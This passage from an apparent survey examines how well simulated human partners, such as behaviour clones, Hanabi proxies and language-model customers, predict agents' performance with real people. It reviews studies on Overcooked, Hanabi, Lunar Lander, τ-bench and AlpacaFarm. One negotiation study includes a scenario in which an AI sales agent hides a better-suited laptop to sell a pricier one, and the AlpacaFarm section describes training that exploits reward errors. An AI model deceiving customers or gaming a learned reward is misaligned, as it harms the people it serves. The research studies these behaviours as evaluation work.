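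|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Clone-trained and self-play agents | Clone-trained far ahead | Clone-trained ahead by less | Same order, smaller gap |
| Strouse and colleagues | Fictitious Co-Play with and without partly trained partners | The version with them ahead | The version with them ahead | Same order |
| Zhang and colleagues | Their combined method and earlier methods | Combined method first | Combined method first | Same winner |
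| Biswas and colleagues | Four agents trained with partner pools, in Counter Circuit | Best agent with people tied for last | Best agent with the proxy third | Reversal |

The first three rows are encouraging, but they are a favourable sample. In each, the winner was a method that the researchers had proposed themselves, and a new method that does badly with a proxy may never be tested with people, even if people would have done well with it. Zhang and colleagues also used all five standard kitchen layouts with the proxy but only two with people.

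Biswas and colleagues compared four methods that other researchers had developed, all of which train an agent with a pool of artificial partners. The methods were Fictitious Co-Play, COLE, the method with hidden preferences by Yu and colleagues, and Maximum Entropy Population, which rewards the partners in the pool for behaving differently from one another. The table gives their average scores.

| Agent | Counter Circuit, proxy | Counter Circuit, people | Forced Coordination, proxy | Forced Coordination, people |
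|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 | 76 | 200 | 57 |
| Maximum Entropy Population | 140 | 50 | 180 | 44 |
| Hidden preferences | 160 | 41 | 180 | 61 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 100 | 23 | 120 | 35 |

The games with the proxy and with people may have differed in length, so only the agents' rankings can be compared, not their scores. In each kitchen, two of the four agents got the same score with the proxy, which leaves five of the six possible pairs to compare. In Counter Circuit, the agent that scored higher with the proxy scored lower with people in three of those five pairs. In Forced Coordination, this happened in only one pair, whose two agents scored almost the same with people.

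The main study had only 31 participants, and Biswas and colleagues did not test whether the differences in order were statistically significant, so some of the reversal may be due to chance. But anyone who had used the proxy to pick one agent for Counter Circuit would have chosen the one that ranked third with people.

The researchers mainly wanted to know how much the two players cooperated to earn their score. They counted the times when one player's action made a later action by the other possible, such as putting down an onion that the other player then picked up. They considered an exchange constructive only if it contributed to the goal, so simply passing an object back and forth did not count. In Forced Coordination, where neither player can make soup alone, the number of constructive exchanges with people correlated strongly with the score (r = 0.81). In Counter Circuit, the correlation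 was only 0.19.

People in Counter Circuit often tried to start an exchange, and the agents failed to take up between 70% and 98% of these attempts. A person can still score well there by doing most of the work alone. The score then depends heavily on how well the agent's partner works without help, and a model of human play may do this differently from a person. This may be one reason the proxy was less reliable in that kitchen, but with only two kitchens to compare, the explanation is a guess.

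### Cross-play and people's opinions in Hanabi

Researchers often use cross-play, rather than a proxy fitted to human recordings, as a substitute for a human test. They assume that an agent that coordinates well with many artificial partners will also suit people. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* describes a large test of this assumption, with people's opinions as the outcome. Siu, Peña and colleagues ran it as a follow-up to their 2021 comparison of Other-Play and SmartBot.

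The researchers first collected published Hanabi agents and had every agent play 125 two-player games with every other. From these games, which involved no people, they calculated average scores and measured patterns in the agents' moves, such as how varied the moves were and how strongly one player's move was related to the other's next move. They also counted obviously good and bad moves, including discards of cards that an agent knew it could play.

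They then chose eight agents to play with 241 people: a random player, the rule-based SmartBot and HolmesBot, Other-Play, a related method called Any-Play, and off-belief agents of levels 1, 2 and 4. Each person played four games with each of two agents, without knowing which agents they were. The first game with each was practice. Afterwards people rated the agent on teamwork, trust, predictability and similar qualities, and the researchers summed six of these answers into a teamwork rating.

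The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with that rating. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means none.

| Measure | All eight agents | Without the random player |
|---|---|---|
| Score with a copy | 0.447 | 0.168 |
| Score with separately trained agents of the same type | – | 0.234 |
| Score with unrelated agents | 0.370 | 0.047 (not significant) |
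| Score with people | 0.350 | 0.203 |
| Variety of moves | −0.086 (not significant) | 0.301 |
| Relation between one player's move and the other's next move | 0.517 | 0.332 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.447 | −0.200 |

Including the random player makes cross-play scores (scores with unrelated agents) look much better at predicting people's ratings than they are. The random player averaged 1.6 points in cross-play and people rated it lowest, so almost any measure that separates it from the others will seem to predict ratings. Among the other seven agents, cross-play scores accounted for about 0.2% of the variation in ratings ($0.047^2 \approx 0.002$), and even scores with people accounted for only about 4%.

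Other-Play and Any-Play had the two highest average scores with unrelated agents, 16.4 and 16.1, but people gave them low ratings. The off-belief agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8 and received some of the highest ratings. In 2021 the same group had left open whether people disliked learned agents in general, and these ratings show that they do not.

People's complaints suggest that cross-play had failed to reveal some basic mistakes. Participants could press a button whenever their partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses that followed a card being played, 43% concerned a card that the agent's information already showed to be unplayable. Of those that followed a discard, 13% concerned a card that the agent's information showed to be playable. Such moves are rare and may have little effect on the score, but a person can see at once that they are wrong.

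Siu and colleagues estimate that a rise of one percentage point in how often an agent discards playable cards goes with a drop of 9 points in its teamwork rating, on a scale of 0 to 35. This estimate needs caution because none of the seven agents made that mistake on more than about 0.5% of occasions. An increase of one percentage point would therefore mean more such mistakes than any agent behind the estimate made, apart from the random player.

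Even a measure that ranked the agents perfectly would have a correlation well below 1 with individual ratings, because each agent has a single cross-play score but different people rate the same agent differently. The significance tests also appear to use hundreds of individual ratings, but those ratings cover only seven agents, so one unusual agent could create a false correlation or hide a real one.

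The outcome in this study was a rating, so the results don't show whether cross-play predicts how many points an agent will earn with people. The researchers also didn't test proxies fitted to human play, because the imitation agents they wanted were not publicly available. The study is good evidence against choosing a partner for people by cross-play alone, at least if it matters whether people like the partner.

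### Building a Hanabi proxy from human games

The simulated partners in the public Hanabi competition run by Dizdarević and colleagues are based on human play. The organisers collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from a website whose players share a large system of conventions, and used them to build four human proxies, two for each group size.

They began with behaviour cloning, using a network with a memory of the game so far. When the two-player clones played with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives and scored zero in 11% and 18% of games. The three-player clones did so in 66% and 76%. An agent tested with such a partner would often score zero because of the partner's mistakes.

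To make the clones more reliable, the organisers trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play. The training minimised

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{play}} + \lambda\, D(\pi_{BC} \,\|\, \pi_{HP}).$$

$L_{\text{play}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which pushes the proxy towards higher scores. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original clone $\pi_{BC}$ and the proxy $\pi_{HP}$, averaged over situations in the game. It is large when the proxy gives a low probability to moves the clone is likely to make. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. The organisers found that training without the divergence penalty produced proxies that were weak, played unlike people, or both.

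After this training, fewer than 0.4% of the proxies' games with their own copies ended with a score of zero. The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points, and the three-player proxies averaged 20.9 and 21.2.

The organisers checked in three ways whether the proxies still played like people. In one, they paired the proxies with the original clones. Most of these teams either coordinated very well or failed completely, and the high median scores suggest that the proxies had kept the clones' conventions. In another, the proxies predicted moves in human games held back from training. The two-player proxies chose the person's actual move 63% of the time, slightly less often than the clones had, and ranked that move among the two most likely 82% of the time.

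The last check compared general habits. In two-player games, people gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they had a token available, and the proxies did so on 45% and 48%. People and proxies also knew roughly the same amount about the cards they played.

These checks all concern play among people, proxies and clones that share the same conventions, but in the competition a proxy has to play with an agent that may use hints quite differently. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that the proxies take the game so far into account and can respond when a partner does something unexpected. But the recordings come from a community with shared conventions, so they probably show little about how its members respond to a partner who ignores those conventions. The organisers say that the decisive test would be for people to play with the proxies, and they leave it to future work.

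The competition's first results for two-player games show what the proxies reward. The table omits the language models that the organisers also tried.

| Agent | Average score with the proxies | Loss when predicting human moves |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief agent, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 7.81 |
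| Clone with further self-play | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0.86 |

Agents that used human data could learn from only the 1,858 two-player games the organisers had released. With access to the full collection of games, a best response to a clone scored 22.59, more than the off-belief agent. The ranking therefore depends on both the method and how much human data it has.

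How well an agent predicted people was almost unrelated to how well it played with the proxies, so a low prediction loss would have been a poor guide to the competition's results. The clone had the lowest prediction loss but also the lowest score, while the best response to a clone predicted people very badly and came second.

Some evidence from people agrees with this ranking. The off-belief agents scored much higher than Other-Play with the proxies, and people rated them much more highly in the 2025 study by Siu and colleagues, though that result is a rating rather than a score. But in Kantack's contest, a program fitted as a partner for a clone of one player beat an off-belief agent when paired with people. That contest had different agents and players, and the players had no reason to share the website's conventions. A proxy built from one community's games may rank agents correctly for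 that community but not for others.

### Failures that an average can hide

Testing with a realistic proxy can still miss a serious fault if the proxy rarely triggers it. Suppose an agent scores 200 in a game unless its partner leaves a dish in a doorway, which makes the agent freeze and score nothing. If the proxy does this in one game in 50 but people do it in one game in five, the agent averages 196 with the proxy and 160 with people.

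Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, looked for such faults directly in Overcooked. They adapted unit tests from software engineering, where programmers check one small piece of behaviour at a time. A designer thinks of an awkward situation that ordinary games reach only by chance, starts the game there and checks whether the agent acts sensibly.

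Some tests started the kitchen in an unusual state, some paired the agent with a partner who behaved unusually, and the rest required the agent to remember what its partner had done earlier. No agent passed more than 65% of the tests.

The researchers also trained and scored agents with clones in the usual way. They reused the recordings by Carroll and colleagues for the existing kitchens and collected 28 to 31 human games for each of four new ones. The unit tests do not replace such scores, because they show whether an agent can handle situations a designer has thought of, but not how often people will create those situations. An agent could pass nearly every test and still be slow, or fail several that never matter in practice. The two methods are most useful together, since the tests can reveal faults and games with people can show how much those faults affect play.

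### What a simulated person makes possible

Besides being cheap and repeatable, a proxy can play enough games to nearly eliminate the effect of chance on average scores. Dizdarević and colleagues could measure a proxy's average score over 5,000 games with a standard error of only 0.03 points. More games make the measurement more precise, but they don't make the proxy more like a person. If two agents rank in the wrong order with the proxy, more games only make that order look more certain.

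The best scientific reason to use a proxy is that it can isolate one factor. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) tested whether human models would need less data if they began with some knowledge of the game. They took a network that had learned Overcooked by self-play across many kitchens and trained it further on examples of human-like play. For comparison, they trained an ordinary clone that began with random weights. The examples came from a simulated human that they treated as ground truth.

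Using a simulated human gave the researchers two reference points that a study with people could not. Because they had the simulated human itself, they knew how well the best possible model could predict it. They could also train an agent directly with it to estimate the highest score that any partner could reach. Because the simulated human did not learn, any difference between agents came from how the researchers had trained them.

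Both kinds of model predicted the simulated human's moves about equally well, but the ordinary clone never delivered a soup when playing with a copy of itself. It had reached a low loss largely by predicting that the player would wait, which was correct more than half the time. The model that began with self-play delivered soups at a rate much closer to the simulated human's. Agents trained with models of this second kind also scored highest with the simulated human in almost all of the five test kitchens, though sometimes narrowly.

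Yang and colleagues also tried two other kinds of simulated human in preliminary experiments, with similar results. But they tested no people, and they acknowledge that the benefit to people still needs checking. Removing adaptation made the cause of the difference clear, but it also removed one of the things that could change how the agents rank when people play.

### A planned test of the rankings

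In October 2026, Simmons and colleagues at the University of Exeter observed that researchers rarely test directly how well cross-play rankings predict coordination with people. They have designed a study to test this in a two-player version of Lunar Lander. One player controls the main engine and the other controls the side thrusters, so neither can land the spacecraft alone.

The researchers trained four types of agent to control the main engine. The first trained with a pool of simulated partners that, like people, react late and overlook small changes in speed and angle. The second trained with a pool made by population-based training, and the third with a pool made by Fictitious Co-Play. The fourth learned together with its partner. Each pool had 45 partners, so that differences between the first three types would reflect the kind of partner and not the number.

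To test how closely the delayed partners resembled people, the researchers had 20 people play the game alone. They measured 22 features of each player's style, such as how long they pressed each control, and combined them into a distance between groups of players. The delayed partners were 4.12 from the human group, compared with 7.41 for partners without delays. Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart. The delays made the partners play more like people, but their play was still distinguishable from human play.

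The delayed partners were closer to people in some habits but not in others. People held the main engine on for an average of 562 milliseconds at a time, compared with 353 for the delayed partners and 98 for the partners without delays. But the delayed partners left the controls alone less often than people did, while the partners without delays did so at nearly the same rate as people. A partner can therefore become more realistic overall while becoming less realistic in particular ways, and the overall distance doesn't show which habits matter to a teammate.

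In cross-play, the researchers tested ten separately trained copies of each type of agent with new partners from all four sources. Average scores were 251 for agents trained with delayed partners, 252 for population-based training, 244 for Fictitious Co-Play and 228 for agents that had learned together with their partner. When the researchers compared two types using only partners from sources that neither had trained with, the agents trained with delayed partners were level with population-based training and Fictitious Co-Play, and about 27 points ahead of those that had learned together with their partner.

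The planned study will have 100 people play alone and with all four types of agent. The analysis will compare each person's games with one another to account for differences in skill. The study had ethical approval but had not yet taken place when the paper appeared.

Cross-play clearly predicts only that the agents that learned together with their partner will come last with people. If they do, this will support using cross-play to rule out poor partners, but it will be little evidence that cross-play can help choose among good ones. The other three types of agent score so similarly in cross-play that a large difference between them with people would mean cross-play had missed something important.

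## Language models in the role of the human partner

A simulated partner in Overcooked or Lunar Lander only has to move, but many newer AI systems work through conversation, so their simulated partners have to talk. Researchers usually create these partners by prompting a language model to play a person described in ordinary words. They do not need to collect their own recordings of people, because the model has already learned from a vast amount of human writing.

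### The simulated customer in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (2024) is a widely used test of customer-service agents, with 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. One language model is the agent under test, and another plays the customer. The customer's prompt contains a goal, some private facts and often a persona. In one shop task, the prompt gives the customer's name, Yusuf Rossi, along with his postcode and an order number. He wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, he would rather exchange only the thermostat. He is detail-oriented and wants to settle everything at once.

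The agent sees none of this. It has the shop's rules and some tools for reading and changing the shop's database, and it must learn the rest by asking. After the conversation, a program checks the result. If $D$ is the final state of the database and $D^*$ is the one correct state, the score is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[D = D^*] \times \mathbf{1}[\text{the agent's replies contain every required fact}].$$

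Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, so an agent that exchanges the right items but leaves out a price the customer asked for scores 0.

The simulated customer is a human proxy, but unlike a cook in Overcooked, it controls what the agent knows and when. If Rossi mentions his second choice in his first message, the agent doesn't have to ask what to do about an unavailable keyboard. *UserProxyBench* (2026) warns that a simulated user who leaks facts, invents them or stops early changes the task, even if the agent's score stays the same. The design has nevertheless spread. *T1-Bench* (2026) uses it for searches, bookings and cancellations in several kinds of service, and other researchers have used simulated users as training partners.

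Researchers can test such a stand-in directly by giving people the same instructions and letting them talk to the same agent.

### Negotiating with an agent that has its own goals

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for conversations in which the person and the agent want partly different things. In two of its five scenarios, a job candidate negotiates salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. One negotiation is zero-sum. In the other, the starting date matters less to the candidate than to the manager, so both can gain by trading it for salary. In the other three scenarios, the agent has a reason to hide something. For example, an AI sales agent knows that a mid-range laptop would suit the customer but wants to sell a more expensive one.

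In the simulations, GPT-4o played both the person and the agent. The researchers gave the simulated person high or low extraversion and high or low agreeableness. They also varied five traits of the agent, including its warmth, its expertise and whether it showed its reasoning to its partner. They report 2,000 conversations, although the ten per combination they describe would total only 1,000. They then recruited 290 people to talk to agents with the same settings, and measured the participants' personalities with a questionnaire. A language model scored both the simulated conversations and those with real people.

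| What varied | Effect with simulated people | Effect with real people |
|---|---|---|
| More extraverted candidate, zero-sum negotiation | More points | More points |
| More agreeable candidate, both negotiations | Fewer points | Little effect |
| Agent shows its reasoning, zero-sum negotiation | Little effect on points | Fewer points |
| Agent shows its reasoning, other negotiation | Little effect on points | More points |
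| Agent shows its reasoning, laptop sale | Lower scores for truthfulness and financial benefit | Higher scores for both |

In the simulated negotiations, the candidate's personality mattered most and the agent's traits mattered little. With real people, the agent's traits mattered more than the candidate's personality, and showing the agent's reasoning had the largest effects. People judged the agent less truthful in both negotiations when they could see its reasoning. The simulated and human results agreed better in one of the scenarios with a secret, where showing the reasoning raised the score for achieving the conversation's goals in both.

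A researcher with only the simulation results would have advised designers of hiring agents to focus on the candidate's personality, not on showing the agent's reasoning. But the difference between simulated and real participants on personality is partly due to the study design. The prompt for an introverted candidate included the words "may be quiet or withdrawn in communication", so a strong effect of personality partly shows that the model followed its instructions. The real participants were mostly agreeable, and the 25 of 290 in the low group were too few to show much about the effects of low agreeableness.

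The reversals over the agent's reasoning are harder to explain this way, because the researchers set that trait identically in both halves. These reversals are still uncertain, since each scenario had 58 participants divided among five versions of the agent, or about 12 per version, and the analysis estimates the strength of effects without testing their significance.

### Success rates with simulated and real customers

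Two 2026 studies replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people and kept the agent, the tasks and the success check. In the larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States. Three people attempted each of the 165 tasks with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose language models that the researchers tried as customers, and reached 77.8% with some of them.

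The other study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), used 18 of the shop tasks and an agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers first ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as the customer, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The agent's success rate across the 18 tasks was therefore 50% with the simulated customer, compared with 45.2% with people in the United States.

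This small difference conceals larger ones that partly cancel out. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On those where it had succeeded three times in five, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. To stop such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues averaged their sizes:

$$E = \sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|,$$

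where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. For participants in the United States, $E$ was 15.1 percentage points, about three times the difference between the overall averages.

The result for the hardest tasks is probably exaggerated. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a $0.8^5$, or 33%, chance of failing five times in a row, so some of those tasks were likely easier than they looked, whoever played the customer. Such chance failures don't readily explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks, so repeating the simulations would, if anything, have raised the 60% figure.

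People also differed in ways that one simulated customer cannot represent. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most groups. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks successfully for white Americans who mainly spoke Standard American English and 39.4% for Black Americans who mainly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the AAVE group in that age range had only 22 members. The simulated customer's average error $E$ was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of AAVE. Success rates for younger people in India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43% and 47% and did not differ significantly between countries.

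An agent's measured success also depends on which language model plays the human. The same GPT-4o agent had a success rate of 67.0% across all 115 shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A laboratory that changed its simulated customer between two tests could mistake a difference of this size for an improvement in the agent.

Neither study shows whether simulated customers would rank several agents as real people would, because each study tested only one agent with real people. Zhou and colleagues tested a second agent, but only with simulated customers.

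### How simulated customers behave

Zhou and colleagues compared the messages that people and models wrote in the same tasks. The table gives their figures for GPT-4o.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
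| Proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, a participant typed only a name and postcode, and had to try again after an error. GPT-4o answered the same request in full sentences and volunteered that it couldn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, compared with the participant's eight. In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, while GPT-4o apologised and asked the agent to add bags to that reservation anyway.

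Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers give agents an "easy mode", because they supply facts early and stay cooperative when something goes wrong. This fits the higher success rates, but the study did not vary these habits one at a time, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The counts also rely on lists of words and phrases, which can miss complaints or produce false matches.

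Seshadri and colleagues also found that their simulated customer was more polite than people, with polite expressions in 39.2% of its messages and 19.9% of theirs. It asked questions about twice as often, but its messages were only slightly longer on average and its conversations took about the same number of turns. Some differences between simulated customers and people therefore depend on the model, the prompt or the people used for comparison.

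The reasons for failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was responsible.

| Who caused the failure | Simulated customer | Real customer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Something else | 8.9% | 2.2% |

A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend more time correcting the agent's mistakes and less on helping it deal with a customer who misunderstands or leaves something out.

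Some conversations counted as failures may have satisfied the customer. The success check accepts only the outcome in the script, so a participant who settles for a different keyboard fails the task. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful. The success rates therefore partly measure how strictly each customer follows a script. The participants were also playing a part, and real customers with their own money at stake might be more persistent or less patient.

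### Changing the prompt or the model

Seshadri and colleagues tried to make an overly polite simulated customer less polite by instructing it to use polite expressions at most once or twice in a conversation. The agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, closer to its rate with people. The error $E$ fell for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for participants from India and Kenya, but rose for speakers of Standard American English and participants from Nigeria. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, though with only five runs per task, some would have moved by chance.

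Zhou and colleagues tried a fuller correction on 50 tasks. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, still well above people's 11%. Expressions of uncertainty rose from about the human rate to twice that rate. Despite the instruction to show frustration, signs of it and other emotions became rarer. The average error in the simulated success rates, compared with the human ones, rose from 18 to 29 points.

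More capable models do not reliably simulate people better. Zhou and colleagues scored 31 simulated customers from 0 to 100 on how closely their conduct, success rates and opinions of the agent matched people's. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

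Four models that other researchers trained to imitate people or play characters scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The agent succeeded less often with them than with people, apparently because the models had trouble following a complicated role. This is compatible with Suh and colleagues' finding that fitting a simulated user to real messages made it a better training partner, because their simulated users held ordinary conversations with an assistant, whereas a customer in τ-bench has to keep track of order numbers, conditions and second choices.

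### Replaying published experiments

*Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the tasks from 12 published experiments on human judgment, economic games and social psychology. Each task tests fewer abilities at once than customer service does. The paper's benchmark, HumanStudy-Bench, covers 45 hypotheses that later human studies support directly or indirectly. One is that people tend to prefer a sure outcome when a choice is described as gains and a gamble when it is described as losses.

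The researchers tested ten models with four kinds of prompt. One gave only the task, and another told the model to act as a human participant. A third added details such as age and occupation, and the last also included a life story. Each combination of model and prompt produced 6,588 simulated participants.

The benchmark measures agreement in two ways. The Probability Alignment Score asks whether the simulated and human results support the same conclusion. For each statistical test, the researchers estimate the probabilities that the effect is positive, negative or absent. With $h$ for the human data and $a$ for the simulated data, the score is

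$$\text{PAS} = h_+a_+ + h_-a_- + h_0a_0.$$

Suppose that, based on the human data, the probability of a positive effect is 0.95 and the probability of no effect is 0.05. If the simulated data put these probabilities at 0.90 and 0.10, the score is 0.86. If they instead put the probability of a negative effect at 0.95 and the probability of no effect at 0.05, the score is 0.0025, even though both datasets contain strong evidence of an effect.

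The Effect Consistency Score compares the sizes of the effects, expressed on a common scale:

$$\text{ECS} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{V}.$$

MSE is the average squared difference between the simulated and human effects, and $V$ is what that average would be if the two sets were uncorrelated. A score of 1 means exact agreement. If three human effects are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 and the simulated ones are twice as large, MSE is 0.31 and $V$ is 0.55, so the score is only 0.44 even though the simulated effects are in the right order.

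GPT-5 Nano with life stories had the best average PAS, at 0.589. Scores on individual tests tended towards the extremes, with 25% above 0.9 and 31% below 0.1. When the human study found an effect in one direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. In the experiment on gains and losses, models often preferred the certain option under both descriptions.

Agreement on effect size was weaker still, with a best ECS of 0.292. Among the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size, and they were more often too large than too small.

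These scores may partly reflect overestimated effects in the original experiments, not just differences between the models and people. One experiment found a difference of 1.58 between offers in two games about dividing money, while two later sources put it at about 0.40. If simulated participants produced the later figure, their effect would be scored as far too weak. Most of the models were also small or inexpensive, and larger ones might do better.

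More detailed prompts helped only a little. Telling a model to act as a participant improved agreement for 15 hypotheses and reduced it for 15, with little change for the rest. Adding age, occupation and similar details raised the average PAS by 0.034. Adding a life story then made almost no difference on average, because gains on some hypotheses offset losses on others. A prompt that makes simulated people more realistic in one experiment may make them less realistic in another.

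### Variable annotators in AlpacaFarm

An earlier case shows that leaving out one human trait can reverse a practical conclusion. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) simulated annotators, the people who compare two answers from a language model and choose the better one. Researchers fit a reward to these choices and train the model on it, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips. Because the fitted reward only approximates the annotators' preferences, training can eventually raise the reward while making the answers worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

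Over-optimisation occurred with choices made by people and by simulated annotators designed to vary in their choices, but not with choices made by plain GPT-4. Researchers relying on plain GPT-4 would have concluded that they could keep training for much longer than they can with human choices.

*AlpacaFarm* suggests that human inconsistency is part of the reason. People disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier choices, which makes the fitted reward less accurate. If annotators choose the better answer 75% of the time, a quarter of the comparisons are wrong, and training can exploit the resulting errors in the reward.

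The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people about as well as another person did. This does not show that a simulated annotator varies enough, because one that always chose the majority's answer would agree perfectly and never vary. Randomness was one of the human traits that mattered for over-optimisation, whereas the results with Carroll and colleagues' clones might have been due to randomness instead of human likeness.

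### Familiar faults and new ones

Some of these problems also affect simpler simulated humans. A clone can behave strangely in situations its recordings don't cover, and a language model can stop playing its role. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, one simulated customer introduced itself as a customer service agent. Researchers also often use one description for all simulated customers, as they often use one Boltzmann formula for everybody, although people differ in their habits and ways of speaking.

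When the same model plays both the agent and the human partner, the two copies may understand each other unusually well, a concern familiar from self-play. The results of Seshadri and colleagues show little sign of this. Their GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.8% of the time with customers simulated by GPT-4o, less often than with customers simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Clones in Overcooked get stuck and cook slowly, so they can make a good agent look worse than it would with people. Language models playing customers are more often too helpful, which can make an agent look better than it would with people. Their patience and politeness probably come from the way developers train them to be assistants, though none of these comparisons tested that.

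Simulated customers also have unrealistic knowledge, because their whole script, including order numbers and second choices, is available to them at every turn. The human participants had the same script on their screens and still made more of the mistakes. Real customers have no script and may not know what they want until the agent tells them what is in stock, so the difference could be larger outside the laboratory.

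## Checks that show when a simulated human has decided the result

An agent may score well only because a simulated customer is patient, or badly only because a clone gets stuck, and the score alone doesn't show this. Researchers can test for it by changing the simulated human while keeping the rest of the experiment the same, or by bringing in some real people. There are six such checks, and the later ones generally cost more because they need new participants. Passing all six would not prove that a simulated human is realistic, since each check detects only certain faults.

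### Use different simulated humans for training and testing

Researchers should fit the training partner and the test partner to different recordings, as Carroll and colleagues did. They should also not use the test partner until the agents are finished, because using it to choose training settings lets the agents adapt to it indirectly. If an agent scores much lower with the test partner than with its training partner, it may have learned the training partner's quirks.

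Two partners can be too similar even when they come from separate data or separate training runs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *ZSC-Eval* that a test is less reliable when the same method is used to make the training and test partners. Simmons and colleagues measured the effect in their two-player Lunar Lander by pairing each type of agent with new partners made the same way as its training partners, then with partners made in three other ways.

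| How the agent trained | Score with partners made the same way | Score with partners made in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| With delayed partners | 203 | 267 |
| With a population-based pool | 278 | 243 |
| With a Fictitious Co-Play pool | 280 | 233 |
| Together with its own partner | 243 | 223 |

The agent trained with delayed partners comes last in the first column and first in the second. Much of that reversal occurs because delayed partners are harder to work with. Every agent scored lowest with them, and this agent's score is the only one in the second column that excludes them. When tested with the same unfamiliar partners, it only matched the two agents trained with other pools.

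This check cannot detect a fault that both simulated humans share. For example, two clones without memory will both fail to learn an agent's habits, even if they were trained on completely separate recordings.

### Train another agent with the test partner itself

Suppose a new method scores 60 with a human proxy. The method may be poor, its training partner may have been a poor model of people, or the proxy may play so badly that no agent could score much higher with it. Researchers can narrow down the cause by training a second agent the same way but with the proxy as its partner, as Carroll and colleagues did for their "gold standard".

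If the second agent scores 130, the learning method works with the right partner, so the first agent's training partner probably caused its low score. If the second agent scores only 65, a better human model would raise the score little, because either the proxy or the learning method is limiting it. Trying another learning algorithm may show which.

Wang and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure called best-response proximity. For an agent $\pi$ and a test partner $\pi_P$, it is

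$$\frac{J(\pi, \pi_P)}{J(\text{BR}(\pi_P), \pi_P)},$$

where $\text{BR}(\pi_P)$ is an agent trained as a best response to that partner. Suppose an agent scores 40 with a beginner, with whom the best possible score is 50, and 100 with an expert, with whom it is 200. The raw scores suggest that the agent suits the expert better, but the ratios are 0.8 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues found a pattern like this in Overcooked. Agents came closer to the best response with moderately skilled partners than with experts, possibly because their training pools contained too few different kinds of expert.

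A ratio near 1 shows only that the agent suits this simulated partner. The second agent may also have learned to exploit quirks of that partner that people don't have, which would set a standard no agent could reach with people.

### Repeat the experiment with other kinds of simulated human

Researchers can pair the same agents with a clone, with separately trained agents and with partners that have hidden preferences, then compare how the agents rank in each case. If the order changes, the choice of simulated human has helped to decide the result.

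Wang and colleagues did this with five agents, which they also tested with people. The table gives the rankings in Counter Circuit. The last column is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

| Test partner | Hidden preferences | Maximum Entropy Population | Fictitious Co-Play | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with people's order |
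|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Partners with hidden rewards | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Clone | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Trained self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

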